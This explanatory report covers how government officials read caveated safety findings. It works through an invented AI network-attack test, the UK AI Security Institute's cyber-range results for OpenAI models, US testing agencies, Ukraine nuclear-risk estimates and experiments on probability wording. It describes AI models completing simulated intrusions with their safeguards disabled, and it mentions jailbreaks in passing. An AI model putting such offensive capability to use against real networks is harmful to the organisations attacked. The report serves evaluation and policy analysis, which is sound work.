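# How officials interpret caveated technical safety findings in government decisions

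## What a caveated safety finding says and how it reaches an official

Government officials regularly make decisions based on technical tests they did not run. Engineers test reactor parts, veterinary scientists assess whether a cattle disease can pass to people, and laboratories test whether AI models can break into computer networks. Each group reports its results with conditions and uncertainties. Ministers, agency heads and their advisers, most of whom have no training in the field, then choose whether to restrict, permit, spend or wait. In this report, a *finding* is a statement of what a technical test or assessment showed, and a *caveat* is any statement that limits what a reader may conclude from it. Psychologists, political scientists and public inquiries have long studied how officials interpret findings and caveats together, and government testing of AI models added new cases in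 2025 and 2026.

### An invented finding

The following example is invented. No laboratory ran this test.

> A new AI model with its safeguards off completed an attack in 4 of 20 runs on a simulated network without defenders. An older model, already public, completed it in 3 of 20 runs under the same conditions. With its safeguards on, the new model completed it in 0 of 60 runs on the same network.

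Safeguards are the measures that stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training and automated filters. A run is one attempt from a fresh start. The last column of the table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each count, at the conventional 95% confidence level.

| Model and condition | Successes | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, safeguards off | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
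| Older public model, safeguards off | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| New model, safeguards on | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to about 5% |

A *test condition* is a feature of the test that may differ from real use. The example has two, safeguards off and no defenders. Testers switch safeguards off to find out what the model could do if they failed. This is routine, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, says that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Both conditions make the attack easier than it would be for a member of the public attacking a watched network. The 60 runs with safeguards on give some idea of how much the safeguards matter, but the finding has no evidence on how much defenders would matter.

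Sampling uncertainty comes from the small number of runs. If the new model's true success rate were 6%, four or more successes in 20 runs would occur about one time in forty. If the true rate were 44%, four or fewer would be about equally rare. Any rate between those two is compatible with the result. More runs would narrow the range (400 successes in 2,000 runs gives 18% to 22%), but the test would still have no defenders, so even a precise estimate would apply only to attacks where none are present.

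A *bound statement* gives only a limit, such as "cannot rule out", "at least" or "none found". One example is zero successes in 60 runs. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/60, or 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The finding also doesn't cover *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, and an official could infer little about them from zero successes with ordinary requests.

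Suppose the evaluators add a judgement: "It is unlikely that the released model will let an unskilled user break into a defended company this year. Confidence: low." *Likelihood* is how probable they think the event is. They express it here as a *verbal probability*, using the word "unlikely" instead of a number. *Confidence* is how good they think the evidence behind the judgement is. It is low here because nobody tested the model against defenders, so the evaluators would readily revise their estimate up or down on new evidence. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "even less likely" is confusing confidence with likelihood.

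A *reasonable worst case* is a severe but plausible scenario that officials use for planning, not a forecast. In this case, someone might find a working jailbreak, use the new model to attack a hospital network that nobody monitors at night, and make ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 89%. That figure assumes the earlier steps have happened and doesn't include how likely they are, but a hurried reader will remember the 89% rather than the assumption.

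The remaining caveat is the *baseline comparison*, which considers what people could do without the system under test, for example with older models or ordinary tools. The older model succeeded in 3 of 20 runs and the new model, without safeguards, in 4 of 20. Seven successes cannot split more evenly, so the test gives no evidence that the new model is better at this attack, but it doesn't show that the two are equal either. Testers would need about 900 runs of each model to detect a true difference between 15% and 20% with reasonable reliability. The evidence that the safeguards have an effect is stronger. If they made no difference, the chance of all four successes falling among the 20 unguarded runs would be only about three in a thousand.

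A real test has the same parts in a less tidy arrangement. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That baseline comparison shows a real step up, which the invented one does not. ("Every completed run" still needs a number beside it. By the same arithmetic as before, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, and thirty out of thirty with about 90%.)

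Some caveats on Zero Energy suggest that the results overstate the models' abilities, and others suggest that they understate them. Help Net Security lists several of the first kind: disabled safeguards, no human or AI incident response, a Windows credential protection switched off, patches from before September 2026, and a router misconfiguration that gave the models a better start than AISI intended. But AISI also said that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI telling readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

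That bound is about the capabilities of the two models. It is a mistake to apply it to the danger facing a well-defended company, because the test had no defenders and so tends to overstate that danger. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence authority, warned against this reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him denying that the test shows a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, so the "floor" reading might be about right for a badly run company.

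### Three true summaries

An official with ten minutes will probably get the invented finding as one line. Here are three candidates, all of them true:

- "In tests, the new model completed a network attack in one run out of five."
- "With its safeguards on, the new model completed no attacks in 60 attempts."
- "A model already on the market completed the attack about as often as the new one."

An official who sees only the one-in-five line has good reason to hold the model back. The 60-attempts line supports releasing it, perhaps on condition that the safeguards stay in place. If a model already on sale does about as well, holding back the new one achieves little, and the money would be better spent on network defence or on reassessing the older model.

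Each line is a *partial claim*, a true statement that omits something the reader needs to judge it. The one-in-five line omits the safeguards, the defenders and the older model. The 60-attempts line omits what happens if someone removes or gets past the safeguards. The comparison with the older model has no figure for that model with its safeguards on, which is how the public uses it. Both models ran with safeguards off, so the comparison is a good guide to what the new model adds for someone who can defeat safeguards, but not for other users.

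A summary can lead to a bad decision even when every sentence in it is true, so fact-checking it will not catch the problem. Whoever chooses which line of the finding to include strongly influences the decision, often without knowing what the official intends to use that line for.

### From the test to the decision

A finding usually reaches an official through a series of documents written by different people. Evaluators write a technical report, and their managers or a communications team write a summary or blog post. Civil servants or political advisers, who tend to know the minister's worries better than they know the test, then write a briefing. The minister or agency head decides, and a press office or speechwriter writes the public explanation. The model's developer also comments, sometimes before publication and nearly always after it. Governments do not follow one fixed procedure,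 and people skip steps when a result is urgent.

The Zero Energy result took a short route to the Prime Minister. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to him directly on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute published the next day. That day, a Monday, Burnham said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. He had seen the test findings before he spoke, according to the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published the findings on the Tuesday, so the public heard his conclusion a day before it could read the caveats.

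By the middle of that week, several writers had described the same test. Much of AISI's technical report was about the test's limits, and the NCSC told organisations in a companion post what not to conclude. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. The company had an obvious interest in repeating that caveat.

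News reports also differed on how long the attack took and what it cost. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours, and TRT Haber added a cost of about $50. Help Net Security reported a median run of 15.4 hours and $168. Both sets can be true if the five-hour run was a fast one. An official who read only the lower figures would think the attack was about three times faster and cheaper than it typically was.

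### The official channels in late 2026

In Britain, the channel is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its evaluators work inside the government they advise. It tests some models before launch. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, an AISI post of 12 October 2026, says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its findings have to work by persuading ministers, developers, and the owners of networks.

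The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Contractors build some of the tests. Scale AI produced a chemistry benchmark with the centre, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that analysing the results and making policy must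 stay with the government.

CAISSI's role in getting findings to officials is changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October based on The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A shorter path could preserve caveats because fewer people would rewrite a finding on the way, but critics whom AP interviewed worry that the White House could alter or mute findings. Without published reports, outsiders cannot easily check which is happening.

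A separate, classified channel dates from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. (The government has other powers: ten days later it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, controls it lifted on 30 June, as Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's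 latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports.)

The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors.

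The form of the output affects caveats as much as secrecy does. A designation is either yes or no, and any ranges and test conditions behind it stay with the people who hold clearances. An official elsewhere who learns only that a model is "covered" gets the finding without any of its caveats.

Companies' own auditors may soon supply findings too. The signatories to a voluntary accord in September agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

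The European Union relies on the developers' own accounts. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report on each model that poses systemic risk and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The developer therefore chooses how to word the finding and its limits, at least in the first version that officials read. The reports may be accurate, but officials should look hard for the kind of omission shown in the three summaries above.

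### What "the official misread it" can mean

Suppose an official receives the invented finding and blocks the new model, and commentators say she misread the evidence. They could mean any of three things.

The official may, for example, wrongly believe that an ordinary customer could complete the attack one time in five, because her briefing omitted the words "safeguards off" or because she did not know what they meant.

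She may have a correct belief but give it the wrong weight. Then she can recite all the conditions correctly, including the 0 of 60 and the older model's 3 of 20, but they don't affect her decision. She would have blocked the model just as firmly if the older one had scored 0 of 20.

An official may also understand the finding and weigh it sensibly, but give other aims priority. For example, an allied government may have asked for a delay, or she may expect to be blamed for an attack but not for a late product. This is not a misreading, although people may have good grounds to criticise the decision.

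An official's caution does not by itself prove any of the three. Every decision of this kind has an *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which acting is expected to do less harm than waiting. If a successful attack would do a hundred times as much harm as a delay, and the delay would reliably prevent it, the threshold is 1%. An official may then understand the evidence correctly and still block the model, knowing that the true rate with safeguards on could be as high as 5%.

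All these officials blocked the model, so the decision alone doesn't show whether an official misunderstood the finding, weighed it wrongly or had other aims. A researcher can detect a misunderstanding by asking the official to state the result in her own words. To detect wrong weighting, the researcher has to change a caveat and see whether the decision changes, which is possible in an experiment but rarely with a real minister. Other aims show up, if at all, in minutes, messages and later testimony.

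## Theories of why limits are dropped, and when ignoring them is reasonable

An official can misunderstand a finding even when nobody has lied to her or been careless. Four accounts from different fields explain how this happens. They differ on where the caveat is lost, which matters to anyone trying to preserve it. Simple decision theory also shows that an official may be right to ignore a caveat she fully understands.

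### Four accounts of a missing caveat

In *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) describe *uncertainty absorption*, in which people in organisations draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence. The next reader can't check the reasoning and can only decide how far to trust the sender. In the invented finding, the evaluators have logs of 100 runs. Their manager sees three success rates, the civil servant who writes the briefing sees a sentence about what the model can do, and the minister may hear only that it "can attack networks". Everyone has done their job, because ministers need summaries to make decisions. If this account is right, caveats disappear when findings are handed on, and more disappear in longer chains.

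Distance from the research may matter even when an official has the full report. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and in his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy* he described a *certainty trough*. The people who produce a result know how many awkward choices went into it, so they are moderately uncertain about it. People who use the result but didn't produce it, such as programme managers, are the least uncertain, and opponents of the programme are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the research therefore dips in the middle. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. His curve is only schematic, so it can't be used to measure how far a given minister is from a test. But it suggests that an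 adviser who depends on an institute's tests will state the one-in-five figure more firmly than the evaluators would, while a lobbyist fighting the restriction will doubt it more than they do.

According to the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people store the exact words and numbers of a message (the verbatim trace) separately from its bottom-line meaning (the gist). The verbatim trace fades faster, and adults tend to decide on the gist even while they still remember the numbers. For example, "4 of 20, safeguards off, no defenders" becomes "it can hack a company". An engineer might instead take away "it can hack an easy target", because the gist depends on what the reader already knows. The theory doesn't treat relying on gist as a defect, and experts do it too. A caveat should survive if it changes the gist, so "only with the safeguards off" has a fair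 chance and "6% to 44%" has very little.

Schwartz and Waters (2026) use a similar idea to criticize AI benchmarks in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. They argue that technical figures without context can make a result more ambiguous to a decision-maker, who needs a simple gist about value and risk. Their example is an "11% hallucination rate", which rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions. Their argument seems right, but they are making the case for their own testing forum, and they rely on earlier research about experts and lay readers rather than a test with officials.

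In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners draw inferences from a speaker's choice to say something because they assume the speaker is cooperating, and so is saying what is relevant and as much as they need. His best-known example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is bad at philosophy, although the letter doesn't say so.

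Suppose evaluators write that they "cannot rule out" that the new model would help a novice attack a hospital. Taken literally, this conveys almost no information, since they probably couldn't rule it out for a search engine either. But an official may reasonably think that nobody would write it without some grounds for suspicion, and so read a limit on the evidence as a warning. Omissions can mislead her too. If the briefing doesn't mention the older model, she may assume that no comparable model exists. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel such inferences. Here, the evaluators could cancel the first by adding "we write this about every model we test". His account applies to writers who are trying to help the reader, and economists have a separate theory of strategic disclosure for writers with something to hide.

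The accounts differ most over remedies. If uncertainty absorption is the problem, sending an institute's full technical report straight to the minister should help a good deal, because it removes the hand-offs. It should do less about the certainty trough, since reading a report doesn't give her the evaluators' experience of tests going wrong. It would also make little difference if she keeps only the gist, which would be much the same a week later. On the Gricean account, a longer report could make things worse, because every routine disclaimer gives her another sentence to wonder about. All four processes could be at work in the same decision.

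### When a caveat should change the choice

The threshold for action comes from comparing the expected costs of delaying and releasing a model. Delaying it costs *C*, whether or not harm would have followed. Releasing it costs *L* if harm follows and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of harm. Delay is better when *C* < *p* × *L*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If *C* is 10, the threshold is 5% when *L* is 200 and 0.5% when *L* is 2,000.

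This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected loss, *p* must exceed *C*/(*e* × *L*), so a half-effective measure is justified only at twice the probability. A caveat should change the choice only if it changes *p*, *C*, *L* or *e* enough to reverse the comparison.

The 20% in the invented finding is the success rate of one attempt, with safeguards off, on one undefended simulated network, so an official can't use it as *p*. To estimate the probability of real harm, the official also needs to know how likely someone is to get past the safeguards and try, how many times they would try, and how much defenders would reduce their chances. Schwartz and Waters compare benchmark scores with clinical trial results, which a city planner can't use to predict how a virus will spread through a particular school system. The 20% may be too high, but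 it may also be too low, because repeated attempts can make harm more likely than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

Suppose the official estimates a 30% chance that someone will get past the new model's safeguards during the proposed delay and make one attempt on a real company. If the attempt is as likely to succeed as it was in the test, *p* is 30% of 20%, or 6%. If the company's defenders would cut the success rate from 20% to 5%, *p* is 1.5%. The older model affects *e*, because an attacker who can't get the new model could use the older one. At the observed success rates of 20% for the new model and 15% for the older one, and if the older model's safeguards are no harder to defeat, holding back the new model would prevent only a quarter of the expected loss.

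| Caveats the official takes into account | *p* | Share of loss prevented | Expected loss avoided if *L* = 200 | Expected loss avoided if *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | all | 12 | 120 |
| No defenders in the test | 1.5% | all | 3 | 30 |
| Older model does nearly as well | 6% | a quarter | 3 | 30 |
| Both | 1.5% | a quarter | 0.75 | 7.5 |

Delay costs 10, so it is worthwhile only where the expected loss avoided is above 10. At the smaller loss, either caveat alone reverses the decision, and an official who has heard of neither will delay a model she should release. At the larger loss, neither caveat is enough by itself, but the two together are. So it isn't safe to go through a finding's caveats one at a time and discard each one that makes no difference alone. (The 7.5 is also fragile, because so few runs can't show how much better the new model is. If it is a good deal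 better, delay could be worthwhile after all.)

The "safeguards off" caveat matters less here. If the official forgot it and assumed that someone was certain to make the attempt, her estimate would rise from 6% to 20%. Leaving the other two caveats aside, both figures are above both thresholds, so she would delay the model with or without this misunderstanding.

Sampling uncertainty leaves rates from 6% to 44% compatible with the results, which puts *p* anywhere between about 2% and 13%. If the official has to decide today, this rule uses only her best estimate, so the width of the range doesn't matter. If she can wait for more runs, she can use the range to judge whether they are worth having. More runs could bring *p* below a threshold of 5%, but are very unlikely to bring it below 0.5%.

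Anyone who wants to ignore a caveat can abuse this reasoning by claiming a loss *L* so large that the threshold is close to zero. No realistic amount of testing could show that the risk is that small, so every model would fail and testing them would have little point. An official who argues this way is no longer relying on the finding, and her critics should ask how she arrived at *L*.

### The risk of Russian nuclear use

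American officials faced a choice of this kind over Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, though they had intelligence estimates rather than test results. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, relay the journalist Bob Woodward's account that the main US intelligence estimate gave a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops at Kherson. The condition matters a lot, because if encirclement had a 20% chance, this route to nuclear use would add only 10 percentage points to the overall risk.

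Writers often give the estimate without its condition. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) mentions that Ukraine was pushing the Russian army back, but gives the estimate simply as a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. Woodward (2025), in *ALL THE PRESIDENTS MEN*, an extract from his book, also omits the condition when he describes the estimate rising from about 5% to 10% and then to "a coin flip". Neither account shows that the White House forgot the condition.

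Some officials doubted the numbers. Woodward reports that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, often found "false precision" in intelligence figures but felt he could not dismiss this one. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that officials also disagreed about how to interpret another intelligence analysis, which described Russian commanders discussing nuclear use. Despite these doubts, the administration warned Moscow of "catastrophic" consequences (Allison, 2025, *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*) and asked the Chinese and Indian leaders to dissuade Putin. Two senior officials told Sciutto that it also began "preparing rigorously" for a strike (*US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*).

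Most of these measures had small downsides compared with a nuclear attack, although a government that issues a threat may have to carry it out. They would have been worth taking if the chance of an attack was 50% or 10%, and probably even if it was 1%, so officials had little reason to argue about the encirclement condition first.

Limiting the weapons that Ukraine received had much more serious downsides. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that even if the probability went from 5 to 15%, "when it comes to nuclear weapons ...". The Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says* reports the remark in a passage about Putin considering nuclear use, and Kwong and colleagues connect it with American reluctance to supply long-range weapons. The words "even if" suggest that he was using the figures to illustrate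 a point, not reporting an estimate.

Suppose the loss is 2,000 and a measure would fully prevent it. At a probability of 5%, the measure is worth taking if it costs less than 100, and at 15%, if it costs less than 300. A rise from 5% to 15% would therefore change the decision on a measure costing 200, but not on one costing 20 or 500. In his remark, Blinken gave a probability and called the loss enormous, but he did not include what withholding weapons cost or how much it reduced the risk. Both are needed to judge whether the policy was justified.

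His critics mostly argue about the missing quantities. Allison judges that US policy looked overcautious from early 2023, with serious repercussions for Ukraine. A senior Pentagon official said, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that American and Ukrainian interests overlapped by about 85% and that the remaining 15% was "pretty important". Ukraine was fighting for its existence, so going without weapons harmed it far more. Its government could agree with Washington on the probability of nuclear use and still have a higher threshold for acceptable risk.

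Desyatnikov (2026) goes further in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* and calls the Russian threats hollow. The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons is weak evidence for this. Its troops withdrew from Kherson before anyone could encircle them, so the 50% estimate was never tested. American warnings and Chinese pressure may also have lowered the risk.

By May 2023 the director of national intelligence was calling Russian nuclear use "very unlikely", according to CNAS's *The Real Russian Nuclear Threat* (2023). The Kyiv Post, citing Reuters, reported that later assessments, made over seven months and again after Washington relaxed its limits on long-range weapons, also found escalation unlikely. An official who understood these assessments correctly could still have wanted to keep the weapons limits, because even a very small chance of nuclear war may be too great a risk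 to accept.

Applying the rule is harder when nobody knows *p*. Kwong and colleagues asked 36 forecasters and subject specialists to estimate the chances of escalation in hypothetical crises. For one scenario involving China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war ranged over twenty orders of magnitude, from effectively zero to about 9%. An official who averaged the lowest and highest estimates would get about 4.5%, almost entirely because of the higher one. If an aide then passed on only "about 4.5%", the disagreement would be lost, as March and Simon would expect. Kwong and colleagues mostly reported medians because of this spread, and a median can fall on the other side of a threshold from the mean of the same estimates.

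### What theory cannot settle

The action threshold shows that neglecting a caveat can be rational, but neither it nor the four accounts of misreading shows how often each explanation applies. Officials' later statements are of limited help, because anyone who overlooked a caveat can claim afterwards to have had a low threshold. Blinken was speaking more than two years after the crisis, when he and Sullivan were trying to shape the public's view of the administration's record, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Jan. 3-10, 2025* (2025).

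The theories do make different predictions that researchers could test. An official who uses a threshold would ignore a caveat when the possible loss is enormous, but respond to the same caveat when the loss is smaller and her estimate is close to the threshold. An official who never took in the caveat would ignore it in both cases.

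## Experiments on probability words, numbers and ranges

An official needs a probability to compare with her threshold, but technical advisers often give her a word. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told senior policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that agreed the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, whose team had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

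The board had approved the sentence without noticing that its members disagreed about what it meant. The chairman's reading is hard to call a mistake, since at least one member had meant a chance as low as 20%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. The table has no phrase for an event with a 15% chance, because "almost certainly not" stops at about 12% and "probably not" starts at about 20%. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. This is close to what "cannot rule out" means today when people use it honestly. Kent also warned that a reader who had seen too many trivial "possibles" might not react to an important one.

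Colleagues who thought Kent's numbers gave a false precision resisted them, and he dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Kent was arguing for his own table and recalling one conversation from thirteen years earlier. But the reader in his story was a senior official who had studied the text closely, and very few of the later experiments tested anyone like that.

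### The climate panel's wording

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, defines its probability words numerically. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Researchers can therefore compare readers' interpretations with the intended meanings, which Kent could not do.

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The participants read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words, and another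 could also open the panel's key at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

The table compares the median best estimates of the first two groups, combined, with those of the two groups who saw numbers in the text.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no number in the text | Median reading, number beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
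| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted phrases at both ends of the scale as closer to the middle than intended, and the shift was largest for "very unlikely". When the text gave no number, a typical reader assigned "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely". This matters because many safety findings concern small chances of serious harm. Suppose evaluators write "very unlikely" to mean 3%, and an official will release a model only if the probability of harm is below 5%. She would release it if she understood the evaluators, but will hold it back if she takes the phrase to mean 33%, or even 17%.

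The separate key helped only a little. Readers with no guidance gave a range wholly within the official limits 6% of the time, compared with 14% for readers who could open the key. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which the panel's key did not list. Putting the number beside the word worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, though the share was still that high when most of these readers had just seen the range in the sentence.

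A 2012 survey by the same group used a nationally representative American sample. Respondents again read the probability words as too close to the middle, and words and numbers together again worked best. How people read the words correlated with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, which hadn't consistently been the case in the Illinois sample. The numbers helped regardless of readers' views.

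The largest study, in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, more than 11,000 volunteers read eight sentences, and most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net that, overall, 27% of readings were correct with words alone and 40% with the number in brackets. Budescu suggested to them that some people had let their own opinion of the event influence their answers, despite instructions not to. If he is right, a better format can't remove all of the error, because some apparent misreadings are disagreements with the panel.

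*Verbal probabilities* tested whether the result holds for intelligence reports, in an online experiment with 924 people. They read statements from such reports that used the official American scale of probability words. When the text included the numbers in brackets, readers' interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% without any guidance. A table that readers could click to open, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. This is a useful replication because a different research group tested a different subject, although the readers were still members of the public.

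One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the existing descriptions. He told SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who reads "very likely" as 70% doesn't know she has misread it and so wouldn't object. Kent's board completed 28 earlier estimates without anyone raising the problem. But Ravindranath may be right about his readers, since many of the officials who deal with the panel have done so for years and none of the three climate studies was designed to test them.

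An official could well learn from experience what a particular adviser means by "likely". The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that most people are fairly consistent in what they take a probability word to mean, though they differ a lot from each other. Some studies dispute that individuals are consistent. The official would have to start again when the adviser left or when a report arrived from another agency.

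Official definitions of probability words can also mislead. The IPCC's "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so an author may correctly use it for an event with a 95% chance. But if readers assume, as Grice would expect, that the author would have written "very likely" if it were true, they will conclude that the chance is below 90%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares this scale with the European Food Safety Authority's and shows that the latter avoids the problem by ending "likely" at 90%. An official who reads reports from both bodies can therefore encounter the same word with two different upper limits.

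### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Evaluators may accept that numbers are clearer but still fear that giving a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this question with 4,249 people in Britain. Three samples came from a paid research panel and were better educated than the general population. The fourth matched the country on age, gender and region.

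Participants read short texts about unemployment, migration, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a verbal statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers then asked participants how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people responsible for it.

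The next table pools the four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) and compare each format with the plain figure.

| Outcome | Numerical range added | Verbal statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Number seems uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of people who saw the plain figure trusted the number more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For the numerical range, the share was about 56%, and 50% would mean no effect. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source.

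As van der Bles and colleagues point out, readers who thought a figure was exact should trust it less when they learn that it isn't. Trust in the source matters more to an institute that hopes officials will read its next report, and ranges seem unlikely to damage that trust.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers, because the verbal statement, unlike the range, didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was. The experiments therefore show that a vague verbal warning reduces trust, but not that a precise one would. Writing "an estimated" or "around" before a figure didn't reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't notice any uncertainty, so an evaluator who writes "an estimated 20%" has in effect left out the caveat.

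The effect on trust also varied between numerical formats. In the third experiment, adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after a figure of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but adding "±99,000" did, and so did giving the range without the central figure. The "±" format did not significantly reduce trust in the fourth experiment, so the difference between formats may not be reliable.

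Readers were poor at judging whether a range was wide. In the second experiment, people who saw a range half as wide as the original found the number about as uncertain as people who saw one twice as wide. This seems to conflict with the Illinois study, in which narrower ranges beside the words led participants to give narrower ranges in their answers. The results probably differ because the two studies asked for different things. A reader can repeat "6% to 44%" accurately without knowing that it is a very imprecise result for a safety test. If the width matters to the decision, evaluators have to explain why it matters.

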